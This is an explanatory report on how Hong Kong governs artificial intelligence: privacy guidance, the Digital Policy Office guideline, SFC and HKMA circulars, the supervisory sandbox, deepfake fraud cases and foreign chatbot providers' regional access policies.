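# Artificial intelligence in Hong Kong: official guidance, financial regulation and access to foreign models

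## Does Hong Kong have an AI law, and what does its general guidance ask for?

Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China with its own courts, laws and regulators. As of December 2026, it has no law written specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). Existing laws on personal data, copyright, fraud and other matters apply to AI. Several public bodies also publish guidance on how organisations should use it, but most of this guidance is not legally binding.

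The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document since 1997, keeps the city's legal system separate from the mainland's. It preserved the common law system from British rule and lets mainland statutes apply in the city only if they are listed in an annex, which includes no AI rules. The mainland's main instrument for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, covers services to the public on the mainland. A Hong Kong company's chatbot therefore falls outside the Measures if it has only local users, but is covered if the company opens it to users in Shenzhen. An appendix to the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) presents the Measures as the mainland's rules, alongside those of the United States and the European Union, and the main text advises firms to follow the stricter rules of any place they serve.

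Regulators divide the work mostly by sector. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises banks and the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) supervises securities firms, and both have issued circulars on AI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) and the Digital Policy Office (DPO) work across all sectors. The PCPD enforces the data protection law, while the DPO sets the government's digital policy and has no AI law to enforce.

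Much of the recent guidance concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Chatbots run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then adjust for particular tasks. Because a model composes each answer afresh, it can state falsehoods fluently, which engineers call hallucination. Even its developers often cannot trace why it gave a particular answer. These two weaknesses are why human checking comes up in nearly all the guidance below.

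### Is a statute coming?

Hong Kong may change its laws to address AI. Since March 2026 a working group under the Department of Justice has been reviewing existing law for gaps. Paul Lam, the Secretary for Justice, told a forum on 2 December that the group had finished a first pass over more than 600 laws and that the government was considering new legislation or amendments, as the mainland financial site Eastmoney reported in *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026). He named three subjects for closer study: crimes committed with AI, which the Law Reform Commission will examine; the safety of minors on social media, including their interactions with AI; and legal liability when an AI product causes an accident.

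All three are studies and belong to a seven-part risk strategy in Chief Executive John Lee's September 2026 Policy Address, which the government's news service covered in *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026). The government has not yet said which of them will lead to a bill.

### The ordinance and the guidance

For now the law that bears most directly on AI is the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO). It is technology-neutral, so it covers AI without mentioning it, and it applies to businesses and government alike. Its core is a set of six data protection principles:

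1. Collect only the personal data needed for a lawful purpose, by fair means, and tell people what it is for.
2. Keep it accurate, and no longer than necessary.
3. Do not use it for a new, unrelated purpose without the person's express consent.
4. Keep it secure.
5. Be open about policies and practices.
6. Let people see and correct their own data.

These duties fall on the "data user", meaning whoever controls the collection, holding, processing or use of the data. A supplier that only handles data on someone else's behalf is a "data processor", and the data user must use a contract or other means to make it follow the security and retention rules.

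Breaking a principle is not in itself a crime, but the commissioner can warn the offender or serve an enforcement notice, and disobeying the notice is a crime. The PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026) gives an idea of how the commissioner usually responds. Three domestic helpers had given their employers' names, addresses or phone numbers to lenders without consent. The commissioner found a breach of the third principle in each case and sent warning letters. None of the cases involved AI, but the same principle would apply to a company that fed customer records into a chatbot for an unrelated purpose.

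The PCPD's AI publications carry a disclaimer that their advice is for general reference only, and an organisation can ignore it without breaking the law if it meets the PDPO some other way. The advice still matters because the PCPD also investigates breaches. The law firm Linklaters says the latest publication is not law but indicates what the regulator regards as compliant behaviour.

The series began in August 2021 with the *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the PCPD asked organisations to adopt three "data stewardship values" (being respectful, beneficial and fair) and grouped seven ethical principles under them. The four principles under "respectful" are accountability, human oversight, transparency and interpretability, and data privacy. The two under "beneficial" are beneficial AI, and reliability, robustness and security. The only one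 under "fair" is fairness.

That guidance was written mainly for organisations that develop AI. Over the next three years, more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones, bought AI from suppliers, which split responsibility between the firm that built a system and the firm that used it. The PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known by its subtitle, the Model Personal Data Protection Framework, or Model Framework, is for the buyers. It keeps the 2021 values and principles and sets out procedures for applying them. Organisations that build their own models can still use the 2021 guidance.

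### The Model Framework step by step

The first of the Framework's four areas is strategy and governance. The Framework recommends that senior management write an AI strategy that states what the organisation will use AI for and which uses it will never allow, and that includes an inventory of its AI systems. A committee under a senior executive should report to the board and oversee each system from purchase to retirement. Before buying a system, the organisation should decide which privacy and security obligations the supplier must accept, what it will do with the system's output, and whether it needs a data processor agreement. Staff should be trained for their roles, so that the people who review AI decisions know how to spot bias and error.

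The next step is a risk assessment, done at purchase and repeated at any significant update. A team from across the organisation looks at the volume, sensitivity, quality and security of the data, what the organisation may lawfully do with it, and how likely, severe and lasting any harm to people would be. Risk depends on the use as much as on the model. The PCPD rates a generative tool for internal translation as lower risk than a chatbot that answers customers directly, and personalised advertising as lower risk than credit scoring, since a bad credit score can stop someone from getting a loan.

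The level of human oversight follows from that assessment:

- If the system is likely to affect individuals significantly, a person should keep control of the decision ("human-in-the-loop").
- If the risk is minimal or low, the system may decide alone ("human-out-of-the-loop").
- If neither suits, people supervise the system and step in when necessary ("human-in-command").

The PCPD's examples of higher-risk uses are real-time biometric identification, decisions on welfare eligibility, the assessment of job applicants and employees, automated credit decisions, and AI-assisted medical imaging or therapies. However, an organisation may choose human-in-command where human-in-the-loop is "not cost-effective or practicable", so cost can justify less human oversight than the risk alone would require.

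The third area covers preparing data, testing the system and running it. The organisation should use no more personal data than the task needs, and use anonymised or synthetic data where it can. It should test a customised model on data that was not used to customise it, and on unusual and malicious inputs. After launch, it should keep logs, watch for "model drift" (a loss of accuracy as real-world conditions become less like the training data), audit the system periodically, and have an incident plan that names who may switch the system off.

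The last area is communication. Organisations should tell people in plain language that AI is in use, unless that is obvious. When a decision matters to them, people should, as far as possible, be able to give feedback, seek an explanation or ask for a human. Organisations should then use complaints to adjust the system's settings.

### A clinic buys a triage tool

Suppose a private clinic buys an AI tool that reads patients' records and reported symptoms and ranks the patients by urgency. The clinic decides which records go in, so it is the data user and must meet the PDPO duties itself. If the supplier only runs the tool for the clinic, it is a data processor, and the clinic needs contract terms that keep the records secure and stop the supplier from holding them longer than necessary. If the supplier also wants to train its next product on the records, that is a new purpose, and the clinic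 must first get the patients' express consent or anonymise the records.

An AI triage tool uses sensitive health data, and a wrong ranking can delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill. Triage is not on the PCPD's list of higher-risk examples, but it clearly meets the test behind the list, which is a likely significant impact on individuals. A nurse or doctor should therefore set the order of patients, treating the tool's ranking as advice, and needs the time and authority to overrule it. A reviewer who approves each ranking within two seconds is showing the "automation bias" that the PCPD warns about.

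Before launch, the clinic would run the tool on past cases that weren't used to tune it, compare its rankings with what clinicians decided, and check whether it does worse for some groups, such as elderly patients. After launch, it would watch for drift, such as a change in the mix of patients during a bad flu season, and keep manual triage ready as a fallback. Its privacy notice would tell patients who receives their data and for what purpose, and should mention the AI. For healthcare, the Digital Policy Office adds in its own guideline that licensed professionals should review AI output that assists diagnosis, and that nobody should reuse the data for insurance or job recommendations.

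Much of this is optional. The law does not require a clinic to have an AI committee or monitor for drift, but it does require safeguards, contractual or otherwise, when the clinic sends records to the supplier.

### What the PCPD found in practice

The PCPD has carried out three rounds of compliance checks. The first covered 28 organisations between August 2023 and February 2024, according to DataGuidance's *PCPD reports on privacy implications of AI after inspections of 28 organizations*. The second followed in 2025. The third began in January 2026 and covered 60 organisations in 16 sectors, including eight providers of medical services and six government departments. The PCPD published the results on 19 May in *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026).

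Of the 60, 57 used AI, and 24 of those handled personal data through it. The findings on privacy and governance cover only these 24. All of them had security measures and gave people a statement about the collection of their data. Twenty-three tested their systems before use. Nineteen kept a human in the loop and the other five used human-in-command. The PCPD found no breach of the PDPO.

Some of the detail is less comfortable. Only seven of the 24 mentioned AI in the statements they gave to people whose data they collected, and 15 had consulted the PCPD's AI guidance at all. The comparison with 2025 is mixed:

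| Practice | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI (share of all organisations checked) | 80% | 95% |
| Keeps personal data collected through AI | 79% | 29% |
| Regular internal audits or independent assessments | 46% | 63% |
| Privacy impact assessment before launch | 83% | 79% |
| Has formulated AI policies | 63% | 50% |
| Board-level discussion of AI | 79% | 54% |

Part of the drop in board-level discussion may come from a different mix of organisations, since the PCPD added five sectors in 2026. The numbers are also small. In a group of 24, one organisation is worth about four percentage points. The figures do not show that governance is collapsing, or that it is keeping pace with adoption.

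Since 2024 the PCPD has mostly extended the Framework to new uses. In March 2025 it issued a checklist for employers writing rules on staff use of generative AI, and later that year it issued a toolkit on deepfakes for schools and parents. It has also set up a pilot "sandbox" with the DPO, in which PCPD staff and technical advisers help 15 publicly funded schools adopt AI in compliance with the PDPO.

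The larger addition concerns agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as handling email or making payments. Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data issued alert cautioning security risks* summarises the commissioner's March 2026 warning about the access that OpenClaw and similar tools have to files, emails and account credentials. The PCPD (2026) published full guidance on 25 August, with nine recommendations, most of them tied to a named principle of the PDPO. It advises organisations to give an agent only the access rights the task needs, and never an administrator account. It also advises having a person approve high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as sending personal data to third parties or permanently deleting it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the organisation remains answerable for what the agent does with personal data.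 The security checklist draws on a mainland standards committee's guidelines of July 2026, so mainland norms can reach Hong Kong as advice where mainland law does not apply.

### The Digital Policy Office's guideline

The PCPD's remit is limited to personal data, but a chatbot that gives wrong legal advice or an image generator that copies an artist's work may not involve any. The DPO's guideline covers these wider issues. The publicly funded Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI) drafted the guideline, which was first published on 15 April 2025. The current version, 1.1, dates from December 2025.

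It has three audiences. Technology developers should set up teams for data, algorithms, quality control and compliance, and put irremovable watermarks or embedded codes in high-risk output such as deepfakes. Service providers, who turn models into products, should run pilots and risk assessments, hire independent auditors, and let users keep their data out of future training. Service users should verify what they get, label it as AI-generated, and respect copyright. Five "dimensions" of governance run through the advice: personal data privacy, intellectual property, crime prevention, reliability and trustworthiness, and system security. The guideline also sorts systems into four risk tiers:

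| Tier | Examples | Governance strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Subliminal manipulation, uses that endanger human safety | Full prohibition, legal liability |
| High | Healthcare diagnostics, autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessment, human-in-the-loop, real-time monitoring |
| Limited | Recruitment tools, educational AI | Transparency, user opt-out, annual compliance audit |
| Low | Spam filters, creative tools | Self-certification |

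The guideline's tiers resemble those of the European Union's AI Act, but unlike the Act, the guideline is not law. No Hong Kong statute backs its "full prohibition", and the guideline appoints nobody to carry out conformity assessments. A developer of a manipulative system would be liable only for breaking an existing law.

The guideline's risk tiers also fit poorly with the PCPD's advice. The guideline classes recruitment tools as "limited" risk, while the PCPD counts the assessment of job applicants among its higher-risk uses and would keep a human in the loop. An employer can satisfy both by following the PCPD's stricter advice. Two of the guideline's passages on responsibility are also hard to reconcile. One places responsibility for accuracy on developers and providers, "not users", while the other holds whoever disseminates AI content ultimately responsible for it. If the guideline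 were binding, a court would have to resolve this kind of conflict.

Version 1.1 has no list of changes. Its three audiences are the same as in the April edition, which Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) summarised. Its references now include three mainland technical standards on training data, data annotation and the security of generative AI services. The mainland published those standards in April 2025, after the first edition.

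### Rules for the government itself

Government departments have had their own Ethical AI Framework since 2021. It consists of a governance structure, ethical principles, a practice guide and an impact assessment for each application, according to a presentation in May by Daniel Cheung, the acting Commissioner for Digital Policy (Cheung (2026), in *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance*). The framework applies to departments as an administrative measure. The Digital Policy Office describes it as guidelines for projects that use AI, and no ordinance penalises a department that does not follow it. The Social Welfare Department points other organisations to an adapted version for general reference.

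Procurement may be a stronger way to enforce the guidance. Under the 2026 Policy Address, the DPO will require strict declarations that any AI product the government buys meets its requirements. Suppliers that want a government contract will have to comply, even if the guidance itself is not legally binding. Lee said the government will share the experience in a more standardised form if this works well.

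### Is guidance enough?

In an April speech, the Digital Policy Office (2026) contrasted its flexible, risk-based framework with "stringent, one-size-fits-all regulation". The office argues in its guideline that AI changes faster than legislation, and that non-binding frameworks in Singapore and Japan leave room to adapt. It says existing law already covers some of the core problems, and that the PDPO is sufficient for privacy disputes over AI. It adds that the government can amend a specific law that gets in the way, as it has proposed to do with a copyright exception for computational data analysis. The office also argues that heavier rules would make the city less attractive to investors.

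Lam would use legislation against harmful applications such as deepfake fraud, and guidance or public education for some other areas, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能* (2026).

The objection to guidance is that it works best on organisations that would have behaved well anyway. The 2026 checks give some support to both sides. Most of the 24 organisations tested their systems and kept a human in control, though no law explicitly required either. But these organisations were handling personal data under a regulator that enforces a binding ordinance, and more than a third had still not consulted its AI guidance. The DPO's guideline has no such legal backing for risks outside the PDPO. Its success is also harder to judge because nobody has published comparable checks on it.

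Deepfakes show the gap most clearly. In July 2026 a legislator asked whether the government would protect people's likenesses by law against AI fakes made without their consent. Sun Dong, the Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, replied that the working group was reviewing existing law. He added that a Law Reform Commission subcommittee on cybercrime was studying offences that involve deepfakes and that a public consultation would come in due course, the same agency reported in *香港研以電腦網絡罪行規管深偽等AI內容* (2026). The DPO's guideline already advises developers to watermark deepfakes, but someone who makes them to defraud people is unlikely to follow it.

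## What must banks and securities firms do when they use AI?

Banks and securities firms have less freedom than other organisations to ignore official advice on AI, because they need a regulator's permission to operate. A securities firm can keep its licence only while the SFC considers it "fit and proper", and a bank must meet the conditions of its authorisation, which include adequate internal controls. The regulators give their advice in circulars, which are letters to the firms they supervise on how to meet existing duties. A circular is not legislation, and departing from one is not in itself an offence, but ignoring one is evidence that a firm falls short of these standards. The SFC can reprimand or fine the firm or revoke its licence, and the HKMA can restrict a bank's business or, in an extreme case, revoke its authorisation. The PCPD cannot apply the same pressure, since nobody needs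 its licence to handle personal data.

### The SFC's circular on language models

The SFC issued its main circular on AI on 12 November 2024, and it took effect immediately. *Helpful Guidance on Managing AI-Related Cybersecurity Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, describes the circular as the SFC's view of how its existing Code of Conduct and internal control guidelines apply to generative language models. The circular covers licensed corporations that use these models in their regulated activities, such as dealing in securities or futures, giving investment advice, managing assets and running virtual asset trading platforms.

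The SFC's circular applies to language models built by a firm, its sister company or an outside supplier, and to open-source models, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*. The circular does not cover other kinds of AI, so a trading algorithm without a language model is subject only to the SFC's older rules.

Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) reports that the SFC had seen firms use language models to answer clients, summarise information, write research reports and code, and inform investment decisions. The SFC supports these uses, but expects firms to match their precautions to the harm an error could do. The SFC's circular has four core principles.

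**Senior management responsibility.** Senior managers are responsible for a model from design to retirement. They need policies for it, a way to identify high-risk uses, and competent staff from the business, risk, compliance and technology functions. A firm may delegate tasks such as validation to another company in its group but remains responsible for the result.

**Model risk management** requires a firm to check that a model works before anyone relies on it, and that it keeps working. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) sets out the steps. The firm tests the whole system, including any filters and document searches between the user's question and the final answer. Where practicable, the people who approve the model should not have developed it. The firm validates the model again after any material change, monitors it for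 drift and documents the results.

How much a firm must do depends on what it has done to the model. Clifford Chance says that fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular task), connecting it to a store of documents or adding outside tools all count as development. Adjusting the basic settings of an off-the-shelf product does not, but the firm must still validate and monitor it.

To manage cybersecurity and data risks, a firm should, as far as practicable, periodically attack its own model to see whether crafted inputs make it leak confidential data or give false answers. It should also encrypt non-public data, control what staff type into the model, and be ready to suspend the model after an intrusion.

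**Third-party providers.** A firm should investigate a supplier before buying and keep monitoring it afterwards. Suppliers often disclose little about their models. When they do, the firm should assess the supplier's risk management as far as it can and test whether the output suits the intended use. The firm also needs a fallback in case the service stops. This is a practical concern in Hong Kong, where some banks have lost access to Anthropic's Claude.

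The SFC imposes extra duties on firms that use AI for high-risk purposes. These generally include providing investment recommendations, advice or research to clients, because a wrong answer could mislead investors or steer them into unsuitable products.

### A broker's chatbot starts recommending funds

Suppose a licensed broker adds a chatbot to its trading app, built on a supplier's model and connected to a feed of market news. At first the chatbot only summarises the day's reports when a client asks, for example, why a company's shares fell. Connecting the model to the feed counts as development, so the broker has to test the whole system from end to end and check that summaries match the articles. The broker also has to vet the supplier and tell clients prominently that they are dealing with an AI that may be wrong.

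Later the broker lets the chatbot recommend funds. The model has not changed, but the use is now high-risk:

| Duty | Summarising news | Recommending funds |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | In proportion to the risk | A person checks the facts before the client sees the answer |
| Accuracy | Good enough for news summaries | Validation and monitoring to improve accuracy to the level that recommendations need |
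| Rephrased questions | Part of general testing | Specific tests of whether the same question in other words gets a different answer |
| Disclosure that it is AI | Prominent | Repeated each time the client uses the chatbot |
| Contact with the SFC | No AI-specific notice | Compliance with the rules on notifying significant changes to the business, and preferably early discussion |

Human review changes the product most. A chatbot that answers instantly leaves no time for checking, so an adviser would normally have to review each draft recommendation before the client sees it. The SFC allows some flexibility case by case. A&O Shearman gives surveillance of communications as an example of where a blanket rule would be impractical, but that is very different from advising a retail client. The broker's older duty under the Code of Conduct to recommend only products that suit the client also still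 applies.

A firm can also become subject to the high-risk duties by accident. If a client asks the news chatbot which bank's shares to buy and it names one, that answer is a recommendation. The broker therefore needs to either block such questions and test that the block works, or accept the high-risk duties from the start.

### The HKMA's circulars, 2019 to 2024

The HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 1 November 2019, sets out 12 principles for any AI that a bank uses, not only language models. The board and senior management remain accountable for all decisions that AI makes. The bank must be able to explain its systems to a degree that matches their importance, with "no black-box excuse". It should test models rigorously before launch, preferably with an independent party, and keep logs for later investigation. It also needs a way to suspend the AI quickly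 and return the work to staff or conventional systems.

Four days later, the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019) added duties towards customers. A bank should tell customers that a service uses AI before they use it, and let them request a review of the AI's decisions. Where appropriate, it should also explain on request which data and factors affected a decision. The HKMA exempts anti-fraud and anti-money-laundering systems from this last duty, presumably because explanations would help criminals avoid detection.

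The HKMA issued further principles for generative AI on 19 August 2024 in *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It asks banks to keep a human in control of decisions during the early stage of any customer-facing application and, as far as practicable, to let customers opt out. A bank that cannot offer an opt-out should let customers ask for a review instead. The HKMA also tells banks to pay due regard to the PCPD's 2021 guidance and its 2024 Model Framework, so it expects banks to consider publications that the PCPD offers for general reference.

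The next circular pushed banks to use more AI to detect suspicious transactions. Conventional monitoring systems flag transactions that break fixed rules, such as a transfer above a certain amount. An AI system can also compare a transaction with the customer's risk profile and past behaviour. In April 2024, HKMA's *Thematic Review of Transaction Monitoring Systems and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had given the results of a review of banks' monitoring systems. On 9 September, HKMA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities* (2024) called the AI systems more effective and efficient than rules alone. It told banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to submit a board-approved plan and study of whether to adopt them by the end of March 2025.

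The banks have since submitted their plans, according to the HKMA's *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). The circular came with a report on how banks of different sizes use AI, including for facial watch lists and to detect company accounts used to launder money for others.

### New circulars on cyberattacks

On 2 June 2026, the SFC and the HKMA each issued a circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks. The strongest models can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help, so firms have less time to install a fix once a flaw is known. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares the two circulars and cites the SFC's figure of 15,877 cyber incidents in Hong Kong in 2025, up 27% from 2024.

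The SFC's circular is more specific. Firms should give each user and tool only the access it needs, and have a second person approve high-impact actions. They should treat emails, documents and web pages as potentially hostile, so that an instruction hidden in one cannot trigger a privileged action. An appendix lists further controls. Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that the SFC expects virtual asset platforms and firms that trade electronically, particularly large retail brokers, to adopt all of them, while most other firms may take account of their size and exposure.

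The HKMA mostly relies on its existing rules. Its *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) asks banks to reassess their defences on the assumption that attacks will become faster and larger, and to prepare to recover from a breach. The HKMA is also setting up a task force to share intelligence and developing a framework for testing banks' recovery, with a first trial planned for late 2026. An ordinance on critical infrastructure also binds banks that the HKMA designates as operators, and the HKMA has issued a code of practice on how to comply.

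### AI agents at banks

The HKMA is still working out its position on AI agents. On 15 October 2026 it published a framework called "ART", for accountability, resilience and trust, which it described as a clear basis for banks to develop and deploy AI responsibly (卢, 2026, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*). It has also issued a discussion paper on how banks should govern agents. The paper proposes customer disclosure, human review and traceable decisions, but creates no new obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill's response to it.

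Thornhill argues that human review can mean either correcting an AI agent's error or explaining the bank's policy. In one invented case, an agent refuses a customer a loan because it mistakes her income for transfers between her own accounts. A reviewer can check the records and correct the error. In the other, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes her income because her contract is too easy to terminate. Rechecking the calculation does not tell her why the bank has that rule, so someone who knows the policy has to explain it. The distinction matters for any bank that promises human review, though nobody has tested Thornhill's proposed procedure at a bank.

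*Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry has welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, although smaller banks could find model governance difficult. In November the HKMA also launched Project SAGE to study AI agents in shopping, corporate treasury and payments between machines, and ways to establish an agent's identity and authority, according to *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

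The HKMA has taken a position on responsibility without waiting for these studies. Raymond Chan, its head of enforcement, said in 2026 that it would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a failure of internal controls (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026).

### How the GenA.I. Sandbox works

Banks can try out generative AI under supervision before they use it more widely. The HKMA launched the GenA.I. Sandbox in August 2024 with Cyberport, whose supercomputing centre hosts the trials. A firm proposes a use, usually with a technology partner, and describes the model and its risks. If the HKMA accepts the proposal, the firm gets free computing power, technical support and supervisory feedback. At the end of the trial, the firm reports what it learned.

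In December 2024 the HKMA chose 15 use cases from ten banks, with four technology partners, for the first cohort of its generative AI sandbox. The trials began in early 2025 and the cohort ended on 31 October, when the HKMA published its practical insights. The accompanying letter, HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), says the insights cover data preparation, fine-tuning, output evaluation and monitoring after launch. The early trials also explored "A.I. vs. A.I.", in which one system checks the quality of another's output. This costs less than having staff read everything, but a checker that has the same weaknesses as the first model will miss the same errors.

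The HKMA selected 27 use cases, involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners, from more than 60 proposals for the second cohort, according to AASTOCKS's *HKMA Announces 2nd Cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox*. The technical trials had finished by mid-October 2026, and more than 60% of the use cases explored AI agents. HSBC tested a tool that turns text into sign language and another that spots deepfake photos and altered identity documents.

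In March 2026 the programme became Sandbox++, which is also open to securities firms, insurers, insurance brokers, providers of the city's compulsory pensions (the Mandatory Provident Fund), and stored-value firms such as e-wallet operators. HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) says the four regulators look for innovation, technical complexity, value to the industry and fair use. Every trial must include safety measures, such as checks for bias and monitoring of output. Cheng's *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (2026) reported that the regulators had chosen 36 use cases by late August, from 30 institutions working with 27 technology partners.

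A bank can use a sandbox trial to check whether a tool works on realistic examples, find faults before they affect customers, and compare safeguards. A successful trial is much weaker evidence that the tool is safe in live use. If a chatbot answers 1,000 test questions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At 100,000 questions a month, that would mean 300 serious errors. This estimate assumes that customers ask the same sorts of questions as the testers.

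In live use, fraudsters also adapt to the tool, and busy staff stop checking its output. The sandbox programme generally lasts six to eight months, including reporting, so it can easily miss slow drift. The joint circular says that the sandbox is not for production-grade deployment and that admission is not an endorsement. Firms must still follow their normal procedures before launch.

### The Arup fraud and other deepfakes

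A company can fall victim to AI fraud without using AI itself, as happened in Hong Kong's best-known case. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video meeting with what appeared to be the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake.

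Police believed that the fraudsters had made the fakes from publicly available footage. The fake people on the screen gave instructions but hardly interacted with the employee, and the fraudsters followed up with messages and calls. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

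Police disclosed the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and investigated it as obtaining property by deception. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. Police had made no arrests by then.

Other investigations have led to arrests. At the February briefing, police described a group that had used eight lost identity cards to apply for loans 90 times and try to register bank accounts 54 times. Deepfakes had fooled facial recognition at least 20 times, and police arrested six people. In October 2024 they arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about HK$360 million from victims across Asia. The scammers used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls, then persuaded victims to invest in fake cryptocurrency schemes.

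Reported losses from fraud in Hong Kong fell to about HK$8.1 billion in 2025, from about HK$9.2 billion in each of the previous two years, according to GRC Report's *Hong Kong Banks Enter 2026 on Solid Footing*. These totals include every kind of fraud, so they do not show how common deepfake fraud is or whether it rose or fell.

Banks need different controls for different deepfakes. The group with the lost identity cards was attacking account opening. HKMA's *Remote on-boarding of individual customers* (3 September 2026) requires banks and stored-value firms to use technology to check that an identity document is genuine and that the applicant is the person it identifies. It also suggests limiting what an account can do and adjusting the limits as the customer's behaviour becomes clear. These limits make a newly opened account less useful for laundering money.

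Identity checks at Arup's bank would have done little to stop the fraud, because a real employee made the transfers. Banks can monitor for payments that a customer has been tricked into making, and they have strengthened a round-the-clock system for stopping suspicious payments. Name matching on real-time transfers helps only if the fraudster gives a name that differs from the account holder's. Money Safe lets retail customers lock part of their deposits until they pass an extra check, so it protects individuals more than companies. Banks that receive stolen money can also try to stop it by looking for accounts where large sums arrive and quickly leave. A company's cheapest protection is probably to confirm any unusual payment by calling a number it already has.

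When these controls fail, it is often unclear whether the customer or the bank should bear the loss. The HKMA's *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond* includes discussions with the industry on guidance for handling customers' scam losses.

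## Which foreign AI models can people in Hong Kong use, and who decides?

Hong Kong's government does not stop anyone from using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and no Hong Kong law forbids it. The American companies that make these chatbots, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide who may use them. Each company's terms allow use only in the countries and territories on its published list of supported regions, and a person who uses a service from anywhere else can lose their account.

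As of December 2026, Google offers its AI models in Hong Kong, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. The American government has directly cut off access to these companies' models only once, for 18 days in June 2026, and that order covered foreigners everywhere. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen are available in the city. Many of them are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a company with its own copy can keep using it without the developer's permission.

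### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists Taiwan, Singapore, Afghanistan and Yemen, but not Hong Kong, Macau, mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend the accounts of people who use its services, or offer access to them, outside the listed places.

Until 2024, developers in Hong Kong could often get around this restriction. Many used OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model and receive answers. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would take further steps to block API traffic from unsupported places. Chen reported in *Tech war* that developers had been relying on proxies and overseas servers, and that the Beijing company Zhipu AI was offering them 150 million free tokens (the small units of text that models process) to switch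 to its models. OpenAI did not explain why it was tightening the block or why it leaves Hong Kong off its list of supported places.

Google also used to keep its Gemini chatbot out of Hong Kong, but opened it to all users in the city in March 2026. American law evidently does not require companies to exclude Hong Kong, so OpenAI and Anthropic are choosing to keep their restrictions, though they may have good reasons.

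### Anthropic's three tests

Anthropic's rules go furthest, because they can exclude people who are nowhere near Hong Kong. The current version of its Supported Regions Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk set out its terms the day before (森焱 (2026), in *Claude 新版地區政策明日生效 香港用家明文不獲支援 海外公司員工亦受限制*). The policy excludes:

- anyone who is in an unsupported region, including an employee of a company from a supported one;
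- any company that is incorporated or has its headquarters in an unsupported region, along with its users and employees wherever they are;
- any company that people or organisations from unsupported regions control or majority-own, directly or indirectly, along with its users and employees.

Failing one test is enough. Three examples show how they work:

| User | Where is the user? | Where is the company based? | Who owns the company? | Can they use Claude? |
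|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a Singapore-owned bank, working in Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Singapore | Singapore owners | No, because of the user's location |
| Employee of a Hong Kong firm, working in London | London | Hong Kong | Hong Kong owners | No, because of the company's base |
| Employee of a Singapore company with a Hong Kong majority owner, working in Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Hong Kong majority owner | No, because of the ownership |

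The first employee's colleagues in Singapore can keep using Claude, and she could too if the bank moved her there. Moving would not help the second employee, because where her employer is based excludes her wherever she works. The third company could become eligible only by changing its ownership. Reducing the Hong Kong owner's stake to 50% might not be enough, because the policy also covers control, which a shareholder can have without a majority.

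The ownership test also applies to indirect ownership. If a Hong Kong parent owns a Dutch company that owns the Singapore one, the Singapore company is still excluded. An international group may therefore have to check eligibility for each subsidiary and office, and cannot give every employee the same tools.

The policy's tests apply to Anthropic's apps, its coding tool Claude Code and its API, and to Claude models sold through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. Anthropic's commercial terms require business customers to comply with the regional policy, so an ineligible customer is in breach of contract even if the software works. The policy does not specify how Anthropic treats short-term visitors, but its location test, read literally, covers a Londoner who opens Claude during a two-day business trip to Hong Kong.

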